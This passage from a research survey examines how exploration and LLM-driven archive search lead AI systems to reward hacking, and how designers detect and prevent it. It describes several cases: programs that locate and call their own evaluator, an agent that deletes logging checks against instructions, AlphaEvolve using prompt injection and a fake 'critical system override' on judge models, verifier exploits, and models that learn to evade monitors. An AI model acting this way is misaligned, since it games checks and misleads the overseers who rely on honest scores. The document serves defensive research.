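The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, or even of reinforcement learning. Thaman calls it observational because the two models went through different training pipelines after their shared start. The overall gap is far too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. The breakdown by type of task is less convincing. Each model had 60 scored steps per type (ten examples of six steps), so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the reported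 rate for V3 on one type is 0.4%.

All 13 models used more exploits on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. This is consistent with honest success becoming rarer while the exploit stays equally easy to find, which would make exploits a larger share of successful attempts. In the earlier example, making honest success ten times rarer would raise the bug's share of rewarded trajectories from about 9% to 50%.

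Exploits also became more common as task chains got longer, rising sharply at five steps. The fifth step was the first where the model couldn't check its own result, because the grader used hidden data. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when a model has to work without feedback. If so, sparse feedback may encourage some kinds of hacking, which would weaken the safety argument for sparse rewards.

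*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks the same models across training stages, which removes some of the differences between pipelines. In training, a model can earn reward by overriding the code that checks its answer. The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, for solutions written only to pass the visible tests. The rate of such solutions rose in all three models during training. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

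The models had learned to tamper with a checker, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their programs. They had apparently learned a general tendency to exploit tests, so they didn't need to find each trick by exploring. That makes it harder to estimate a model's hacking rate from how thoroughly it explored any one environment. The experiment compares stages of training, and reinforcement learning both tries new behaviour and reinforces it, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of exploration from the effect of reinforcement.

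### Finding an exploit and reinforcing it

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, helps to separate these effects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track how common a trait becomes during reinforcement learning. For a behaviour that an agent either shows or doesn't, and ignoring other sources of change, the equation reduces to

Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w̄.

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, w₁ is how strongly training reinforces those attempts, w₀ is how strongly it reinforces the others, and w̄ is the average. Exploration affects p, and the reward affects the difference between w₁ and w₀. If either p or that difference is zero, the behaviour doesn't spread.

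Once training has started to reinforce an exploit, its initial rarity makes little difference to how soon it becomes common. Suppose training reinforces the exploit twice as strongly as anything else, so that the ratio of exploiting to honest attempts doubles each round. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 10,000 makes up more than half of all attempts after 14 rounds. If wider exploration makes it a hundred times as common at the start, it passes half after seven rounds.

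An exploit's rarity matters much more before it first occurs than after. With 1,000 attempts per round, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts first appears after about ten rounds on average. One that occurs once in ten million takes about 10,000 rounds, and training cannot reinforce it until then. Wider exploration should therefore have the greatest effect on very rare exploits, while the size of the reward matters more for exploits that the agent already tries occasionally.

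A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows this with a toy policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the action's quality but not on a second trait, which the researchers correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

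Training might teach a model to look through every file because this helps with honest work, but the same habit would also lead it to more leaked answers. A rise in hacking after training would then come partly from better exploration, even if training had never rewarded a hack.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related mathematical framework that describes which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis.

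For example, suppose a program divides 1,000 rounds of training equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced in ten rounds, while a strategy of seeking reward wherever it can be found may be reinforced in all 1,000. That strategy can therefore become more common than the trick even if it starts out much rarer. The training covers more environments, but the agent doesn't search any of them more thoroughly, so the prediction concerns a different kind of breadth from Go-Explore's.

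Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different points in a training run and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the effect may simply depend on the kind or amount of training.

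### Experiments that come closest to isolating exploration

The simplest way to widen a search without changing the model is to draw more samples. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for what people want, and smaller, less accurate ones to choose among the answers. As n grew, the chosen answers kept scoring higher on the smaller models, but their scores on the large model rose at first and could then fall.

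They found that the true score followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The value of d grows very slowly with the number of samples n, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.9 at n = 10,000.

The model never changes in this experiment, so differences in capability can't explain the effect of a wider search. But keeping the best of 10,000 answers instead of the best of ten both widens the search and makes selection much stronger, so the experiment can't separate those two effects. It also measures a loss of quality rather than the number of separate hacks.

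*Motif* directly compares agents with and without an exploration bonus on one exploit, and only the agent with the bonus learned the hallucination trick. But the bonus also made the agent more capable. Rewording the instructions used to create the bonus was enough to prevent the trick, so the result depended on where the bonus led the agent as well as how widely it explored.

Go-Explore shows that wider exploration doesn't always produce more exploits. In its 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, searches with domain knowledge covered far more of the game than searches without it. The treasure room curse appeared in the best trajectory of most of the narrower searches that finished the first level, but in none of the best trajectories from the wider searches. The wider searches also favoured later levels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

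Checking every trajectory in each archive, not only the best one, would distinguish how often each kind of search found the bug from how often it kept it.

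## Archive search driven by language models

Most of the archive methods described so far used hand-written rules to decide which state to return to, how to explore from it and what counted as new. A language model can make all three decisions instead. It can also search through computer programs rather than game states, where the shortcuts are different because a program may be able to access the code that scores it.

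### Intelligent Go-Explore

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces each of Go-Explore's hand-written rules with a query to the language model GPT-4. The prompt describes the environment and Go-Explore's strategy. The model picks the most promising state from a numbered list of stored states, and the program restores it in the simulator. The model then chooses a short series of actions from there, with a reminder of what it has already tried from that state. It also decides whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. In larger environments, the program stores every new state first, and the model later removes the uninteresting ones.

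Lu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and follows instructions such as putting one object next to another. TextWorld is a set of text adventures played with typed commands. They compared the method with others, including GPT-4 choosing actions without an archive; ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action; and Reflexion, which also has the model learn from its last attempt.

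The Game of 24 allows at most 1,152 sequences of operations per problem, so even a blind search succeeds eventually. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations and was 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, the next best method. Only Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in the TextWorld game Coin Collector, where the agent has to find a coin in a maze of rooms.

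The researchers also replaced the model's decisions one at a time: they selected states at random, selected actions at random, or kept every state instead of filtering. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | TextWorld, cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
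| No filtering of the archive | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Go-Explore with a visit-count rule | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The model's choice of actions mattered most in the two longer tasks. In the cooking game, the agent never succeeded with random actions, even though the model still chose the states and filtered the archive. Its choice of states also mattered, especially in BabyAI. Each figure for BabyAI and TextWorld comes from only 25 runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

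The last row is a harsh test of the older method, which had only 250 steps in BabyAI, while the original Go-Explore used millions or billions. The comparison therefore measures how much GPT-4's knowledge helps when very few steps are allowed. That knowledge, such as what keys, doors and ovens are for, is still domain knowledge, although it comes from the model's training data and not from a designer.

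Since the model selects states by how interesting they are, a high score doesn't guarantee a state a place in the archive. This might make the agent less likely to exploit the treasure room curse, because a model could classify another gem in the same room as nothing new. But Lu and colleagues present finding things nobody anticipated as a main advantage of their method, and those finds could include unknown bugs. They suggest that careful prompts could steer the agent away from unsafe behaviour, but they didn't test this.

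### Keeping a map without a language model

A good record of what the agent has tried can be valuable even without a language model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested this on the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. The preview had six games with 52 levels. The only feedback is the start of the next level, so the reward is sparse. In some games, the player can click on any of 4,096 pixels.

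The program builds a graph of each level, with distinct screens as nodes and actions as edges to the screens that follow. It divides each screen into areas of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. If the current screen has promising actions that the program hasn't tried, it tries one at random. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one. It tries less promising actions only when no untried promising ones are left.

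The program returns to an archived state by replaying known moves, which works because the games are deterministic. It also hides the bar that counts down the remaining steps, because otherwise every moment would look like a new state. Badia and colleagues suspected that the timer in Pitfall caused the same problem.

With 4,000 actions per game, the program completed 19 levels, compared with nine for random play. On the three private games alone, it completed ten levels, random play completed six, and an entry that had GPT-4.1 write code to play the games completed five. In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 levels. These results date from the 2025 preview, so they don't show how newer models would do. A method that learned from experience, without a map of this kind, took first place.

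In the official test, the explorer failed several levels because of a programming error. When an action reset the game, the program did not mark it as tried. If that action was the nearest one still marked untried, the explorer chose it repeatedly and kept restarting the level.

The two experiments used very different games, so they can't show whether the model or the record matters more. In a kitchen, a language model can guess which action is useful. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make such guesses hard, which probably gives systematic search more of an advantage.

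### Programs in the archive

The same loop can search for a computer program that does a job well. A language model receives one or more stored programs and writes a changed version. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, which is added to the archive if it scores well enough. When the archive is full, the lowest-scoring program is removed.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is an archive search driven by a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) explains it with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. An older method would add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead edits a program that draws the whole network, because good solutions often have a short description in code.

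The parts correspond roughly to those of Go-Explore:

| Go-Explore | Program search |
|---|---|
| Stored state | A program with its score |
| Cell | A group of similar programs, or a rule that rejects near-copies |
| Return step | Copying the program's text into the prompt |
| Random exploration | The language model's changes to the program |
| Reward | The evaluator's score |

The comparison fails because a stored program is a complete candidate solution, whereas an agent must still act from a stored game state. Program search is therefore closer to MAP-Elites, which stores policies. Returning to a stored program only requires copying its text, so nothing like derailment can occur. The program is also ready to use, so no policy has to be trained afterward to repeat what the search found.

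In its usual mode for mathematics, AlphaEvolve gives each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. The next program starts from the improved version, much as Go-Explore starts from a saved state in the game. If a faulty check accepts an invalid construction, later programs may therefore build on it.

The stored programs can themselves be agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and an archive that stores the resulting versions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the archive grows into a branching tree, so the search can follow several lines of development at once. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search with a measure of each clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can still be a good starting point if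 its descendants do well.

### Diversity and better programs

Go-Explore was built on the idea that a search should keep many different starting points, but the evidence for this in program search is mixed. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) built 12 simple search programs and tested them on five tasks, including packing circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. As each search went on, the new solutions became more alike.

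Rejecting solutions that were too similar to stored ones made the searches more varied, but it didn't reliably improve the best score and sometimes lowered it. Three well-known search programs designed to encourage variety didn't consistently beat the simple ones either.

Sakarvadia and colleagues improved results by giving the search a better starting point. They spent part of the budget on independent attempts from the same seed, then continued the search from the best of them. This raised the final score by 2% to 21% in the three well-known programs. The independent attempts were more varied than the later ones, so the result isn't evidence against exploration in general. It suggests that variety is more useful at the beginning than throughout.

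Georgiev and colleagues noticed that AlphaEvolve runs using only expensive language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one as well. They think the cheap model's ideas were worse on average but added variety.

### Programs that looked for their own evaluator

One of the five tasks, CloudCast, asks for an algorithm that sends data between cloud computing services as cheaply as possible. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars), so a cost of $99 scores 0.01. Sakarvadia and colleagues read the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and found some that didn't plan the transfers from the information provided.

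One such program inspected the call stack, the record of which functions are running and which function called each one. It searched for functions associated with the words "sim", "eval" and "runner" to find the evaluator that was grading it. It then tried to use that evaluator to score different plans so that it could return the best one.

The plans it chose may really have been cheap in the simulator. But the task was to find an algorithm that could plan transfers from data about the network, and this one depended on the scoring code. It would lose its advantage in normal use, when no evaluator is running.

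Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while hacked ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every CloudCast program above 0.015. This rule is convenient, but it misses hacks that score lower and would also discard a genuine breakthrough. A score of 0.015 requires cutting the cost to about $66, which nobody has shown to be impossible.

The experiment could also have tested whether wider exploration produces more shortcuts. The researchers ran CloudCast with dozens of search programs that encouraged variety to different degrees. They could have compared these directly by counting the hacked programs each one produced, but they reported only examples of hacked programs and the score filter.

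The *Darwin Godel Machine* experiments produced a similar case. A coding agent sometimes writes as if it has used a tool when it hasn't, and the researchers wanted the system to correct this behavior in itself. They added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

Agent 114 in the archive scored highly without solving the problem. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the imitation. The evaluator couldn't distinguish this from a real solution. Agent 96 improved the logging and made some real progress, with a score of 1.67.

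Both cases fit only loosely into the earlier division between flawed rewards and flawed environments. The fault in CloudCast was that the program could reach the evaluator from where it ran. In the other case, the agent could edit part of the measurement system. By contrast, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge can exploit the scoring but has no action that opens the scoring code.

### Loopholes in mathematical scores

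Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve repeatedly found loopholes in their evaluators for mathematical problems, even though a computer can often check answers to such problems exactly. A common cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points, the function can dip below zero between them.

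The researchers designed some scores to block such shortcuts. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. A program can come close to meeting this condition by crowding corners together, without solving the problem, so they divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which gave crowded polygons a bad score. In a problem about cylinders that touch one another, they required all the contacts to lie within a limited box, because a program could otherwise exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel.

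A score can also be narrower than the instructions. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. AlphaEvolve's instructions were to find a method that worked for grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for those sizes, but its results for other sizes, which did not affect its score, were inconsistent.

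*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a subtler loophole. The project used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that falls as a geometric procedure makes progress. The programs' input included a count of certain objects the procedure had created so far. This count works like a clock, so a program could use it to make its output fall over time without measuring geometric progress. This happened in the first few runs. Redesigning the score and the data took more time than any other part of the project.

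AlphaEvolve made real discoveries despite these loopholes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems and matched them on 36. By May 2026, it had also helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

Mathematicians can check a final construction separately from the program that found it, for example by testing whether a network of 50 points contains a triangle. The quality of a CloudCast algorithm is harder to verify independently, because the simulator supplies the costs. Mathematicians still have to choose the right thing to measure, which *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists among the tasks that remain with them.

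### Talking a judge into a better score

When another language model helps evaluate programs, a program can also try to influence that model with words. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. A program could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a second model that knew the answer.

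At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later, AlphaEvolve found that certain wordings made the second model repeat the formula in its reply, even though it had been instructed never to reveal the function completely. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract the formula. The researchers responded by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers.

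The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two questions. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always win $110. In practice it won $83 on average, because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about what they would say if asked something else.

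AlphaEvolve first tried to make the questions clearer, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides another model's instructions. In its notes, it described the plan as an attack on "the framework of the simulation itself". It earned $98 with a request to answer as the truthful guard would, then $103 with a false report of a system error, and finally the full $110 with a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

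Each step scored slightly higher than the last, so selection by score led from honest clarification to manipulation. The original strategy had been correct, and the unreliable guards were a fault in the evaluation. But the final program no longer solved the puzzle, because it cancelled the rule that some guards lie.

A language model can also judge what counts as new. Dharna and colleagues describe how a system called ACES filled an archive with programming puzzles, sorted by the skills needed to solve them. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills. In an experiment that began with three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that falsely described simple code as requiring a range of advanced skills. The second model relied on these comments when labelling the puzzles, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles.

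The fault was in how the archive grouped its entries into what Go-Explore calls cells. The search had found a way to make old material count as new, much as the animated water did in Pokémon Red. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe, and the archive kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some prompts were so strange that the second model classified harmless answers as unsafe, so the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work. A judge that compared answers with each other made this mistake less often.

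### Aiming at a loophole

A language model can search for bugs that random actions would find only by chance. Suppose that the code for inspecting the call stack takes a single line of 20 characters. There are about 4 × 10^39 ways to fill such a line with keyboard characters, so random edits would practically never produce it. A model trained on a lot of code has learned that the call stack exists and that evaluators tend to have names like "eval".

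Using a language model to guide the search weakens the link between how widely a system searches and how likely it is to find a rare exploit. Go-Explore needed hundreds of millions of frames to reach the treasure room where it found the curse. AlphaEvolve typically needs only thousands of samples from its language model, yet it found several loopholes that depend on understanding how a check works or how another model will react.

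Knowing the details of a check seems to help a model hack it. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* experiments, the agent hacked more often when the researchers didn't hide the checking functions from it. But a model may not need to see them. The CloudCast program searched for several likely names, which suggests that the model that wrote it was guessing the evaluator's name. In the logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve used the scores and replies to identify the guards as the weak point.

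Dharna and colleagues conclude that language models and similar systems "supercharge" the older kinds of reward hacking. Their cases support this claim for the variety of exploits, but don't show that exploits are more common than with random search, because the collection consists of surprising examples and has no count of uneventful runs.

Unlike a random search, a language model that understands a loophole could in principle also understand that its designers wouldn't want it used. But the agent that removed the markers had explicit instructions to leave them alone, and the search kept the agent's high score anyway.

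## Ways to detect and prevent unintended shortcuts

Designers could stop an agent from exploiting the treasure room curse by fixing the game before the search starts, steering the search towards later levels, deleting the affected trajectories before training a policy, changing how the policy learns from them, or testing the finished policy for the bug. Acting early saves the most effort but requires designers to foresee the loophole. If they wait, they can deal with whatever the search has found, though the agent may have learned to rely on it by then.

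### Repairing the environment before the search

Designers can usually repair a flaw once they know about it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find flaws automatically in tasks where a program, the verifier, checks the result and assigns the reward. One model, the hacker, tries to earn full reward without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the verifier to block the trick. A third does the task as intended, to check that the verifier still accepts real solutions. The hacker then attacks the revised verifier.

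One of their test cases was KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its verifier measured speed with a timing function that a submission could replace with one that always returned zero, so any program could appear infinitely fast. The repairs cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to 0%. For attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without those exploits as hints, the rate fell from 76% to 0%, even though the weaker Gemini 3 Flash had made the repairs.

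On Terminal Bench, a collection of varied computer tasks, the success rate of attacks made without hints fell only from 39% to 17%. Each Terminal Bench task has its own checks, whereas the KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a single fix protects all of them.

Hackers found more shortcuts when they could read the verifier's code. KernelBench calculates speed-up by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. One hacker with this access slowed down the reference program, which raised the measured speed-up to 93,862 times. No hacker found this trick in 49 attempts at the same task without access to the code.

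Repairs can also block legitimate solutions. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers checked each repair only against the reference solution. The fixer then blocked a valid way of compiling custom code along with the real exploits, and nothing in the loop revealed the mistake.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added a step before the loop. They moved the verifier into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files the task was supposed to produce. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs.

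| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Verifier in a separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separate sandbox and repeated repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

The sandbox stopped most of the published exploits but did little to hinder an attacker who could read the verifier. In one task, the copied files still included tests, so a submission could replace the real tests with its own. Repeated repairs helped, but an attacker who could read the verifier still succeeded in most attempts.

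Some of the remaining gap comes from the need to protect honest solutions. Zeng and colleagues also tried a single round of repairs based on up to 15 attacks. With checks to protect honest solutions, informed attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Without those checks, informed attacks succeeded 72.5% of the time, but the success rate of honest solutions fell to 83.0%.

### Termination rules and missing constraints

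Sometimes the environment works properly, but the designers have left out a constraint. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It could puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt forever.

The designers could subtract points or end the episode when the bag breaks. A penalty has to exceed everything the robot can gain afterwards. If the robot earns one point per step from dirt, a 50-point penalty fails if more than 50 steps remain. Ending the episode works however many steps remain, because the robot can earn nothing more.

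Termination rules can also prevent harmless behaviour, such as sacrificing lives in Montezuma's Revenge. Stating a constraint in words is even weaker, as shown when the coding agent removed its markers against instructions. Designers may also fail to think of a constraint. In Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's example, a vacuum cleaner might break a vase because it had never encountered one in training.

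### Steering the search

Designers can make the search favour progress over score. In Montezuma's Revenge, favouring trajectories that reached the highest level kept the curse out of every run's best trajectory, because the curse couldn't raise the level number. Many tasks have no level number, and a measure that designers invent may have its own loopholes, as the NetHack score did.

The program could also record how reliably the agent reaches each cell. For example, it could require a new route to work ten times in a row before replacing the stored one. A route that works half the time would pass this test about once in 1,000 trials, while one that works 95% of the time would pass in 60% of them. The test requires the agent to play each return in full, and it doesn't catch a bug that works every time.

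A stricter search could avoid certain outcomes altogether. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman call this selective discovery and suggest two benchmarks for it, though they did not run either. In one, a program must find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. In the other, a MAP-Elites search must find good solutions for some cells of its grid without ever finding high-scoring ones for a forbidden set of cells. Both are difficult because the program has to predict the result of a policy before trying it, and such searches are useful largely because their results are hard to predict.

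### Inspecting the archive before training

When exploration and policy learning are separate, designers can examine what the search found before any network learns from it. In a deterministic game, they can replay the stored trajectories exactly. The Pitfall demonstrations lasted at most ten minutes each (9,000 steps), so a person could have watched all four in 40 minutes before starting a training run that took four and a half days. Policy-based Go-Explore doesn't allow this review before training, because it trains its network throughout.

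People can't watch everything in a large archive, but programs can help. Zhong and colleagues asked three language models to cheat on 1,968 tasks and collected 4,848 attempts that passed the verifier. Another model classified 75% of these as hacks. The researchers checked its verdicts for the first 49 tasks with at least one reported hack and found no false alarms. This check couldn't reveal hacks that the model had missed.

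Running extra tests can also help detect shortcuts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 trajectories from the data used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task description mentioned. The checks on this and one other set of training data cost about $73, very little compared with the cost of training on faulty examples.

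Inspection depends on someone recognising the problem, as the researchers did with the treasure room curse. Deleting demonstrations leaves the game and its reward unchanged, so a policy that learns to reach the treasure room legitimately could still discover the curse while practising there.

### When a score looks too good

A score limit is the easiest filter to apply and works well when the highest legitimate score is known. Pitfall has a maximum of 112,000 points, so any higher score must come from a fault. The CloudCast score filter was based only on the scores of legitimate programs seen so far, which a search for better programs is supposed to exceed.

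A filter based on what experts considered plausible would have removed some of the best results of earlier searches of this kind. Dharna and colleagues mention automated systems that proposed physics experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. They also describe how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered the standard corner patterns of Go and then abandoned some of them for its own patterns, which top players now study and use.

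Using the limit to choose which results to inspect is safer than using it to delete results, though it takes more work. A speed-up of 93,862 times is almost certainly false, but a speed-up of three times could be a trick or a discovery, and the only way to tell is to inspect the program. Inspection suits searches for a mathematical object or a program better than searches for a policy, because a person can check an object or program directly.

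### Penalties that drive hacking out of sight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers can add a monitor, a program that flags suspicious attempts, and subtract reward for each attempt it flags. But if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, the penalty encourages the agent to use them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem and proposed an alternative in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

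Their main experiment used the *Countdown-Code* environment, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and the code that tests it, and earns the reward if the two agree. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every case of the first trick and no cases of the other two.

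With no monitor, Qwen3-8B learned to replace the test in most attempts. When a monitor penalized this, the model stopped doing it entirely but removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor did not detect. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and controls which part of the network learns from each attempt:

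1. Add two sets of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to a model whose existing parameters stay fixed.
2. Let the model attempt the task with both adapters switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model on separate tasks without loopholes, with only the retain adapter switched on.
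5. After training, remove the forget adapter.

The model gains nothing by evading the monitor, because being caught doesn't reduce its reward. It still cheats during training, but much of what it learns about cheating ends up in the part of the model that the designers later remove.

In *Countdown-Code*, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one adapter was removed, so most of the effect came from the routing.

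The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the reward gave extra points for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detected all of these except "indeed". When flagged attempts were penalised, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, leaving flagged attempts out of training had much the same effect as penalising them, and almost all the remaining hacks were ones the monitor could not detect. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested, although in these environments its retain adapter received some training with a penalty.

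A third experiment used supervised learning to train Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at computer tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When the prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did so on 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the comparison was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

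### Why gradient routing might work, and when it fails

Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that a model already earning full reward through a detectable hack gets no extra reward for finding another, so leaving one known loophole open may keep the model from exploring further and finding unknown ones. This fits the *Countdown-Code* result, where the undetectable tricks never became common, but it can't explain the supervised experiment, in which the model didn't explore.

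The second explanation is that the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, so they cause only small updates to the retain adapter. The third is that those updates mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter has already learned. The evidence for both is limited.

GRAFT fails if the model cheats in every attempt, because the model then has no successes without cheating to learn from. This happened in a version of a toy sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. And if the undetected hacks have too little in common with the detected ones, removing the adapter won't remove them.

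The experiments show that penalties can hide cheating, but not how often they do, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail. The monitors were also simple rules, and a language-model monitor might have less predictable blind spots. A simpler method, which requests the bad behaviour in the training prompt and removes the request afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half of the *Countdown-Code* prompts allowed cheating.

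### Testing with checks the search never saw

After training, designers can test the policy in ways that its reward did not include. Coding benchmarks do this with hidden tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), both weaker and stronger models scored nearly full marks on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower for the weaker models and somewhat lower even for the strongest.

*Countdown-Code* warns that such a gap can overstate cheating, since a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through an ordinary mistake. It therefore counted a hack only if the program copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that wouldn't work in general. Stronger models may have had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* because they make fewer ordinary mistakes.

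For agents trained in a simulator, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman suggest using a second, more accurate simulator as a stand-in for the real world. An easier option is to change some physical constants, such as the strength of gravity. A trick that depends on one simulator's errors should then fail, much as random delays during training remove tricks that depend on luck. This doesn't detect flaws that both simulators share, including flaws in the reward if both use the same reward.

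Another approach is to plant loopholes so that a program can record exactly when an agent uses one, without a judge having to interpret the agent's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in computer tasks. An earlier version for text games hid a file containing the solution and flagged any agent that read it. But an agent that ignores the planted loopholes may still use others, and designers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

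All hidden checks weaken with repeated use, because designers who keep retraining until a policy passes are also selecting for policies that exploit flaws in the checks.

### Searching for crashes on purpose

A search method that is good at finding faults can test a system before anyone relies on it. In adaptive stress testing, the agent controls the surroundings of a system, such as a self-driving car, and earns reward for making it fail. To steer the agent toward the most likely failure, each action a carries a penalty of −log P(a), which is 2.3 for an action with a probability of 10% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. The agent also receives a very large penalty if a run ends without a failure.

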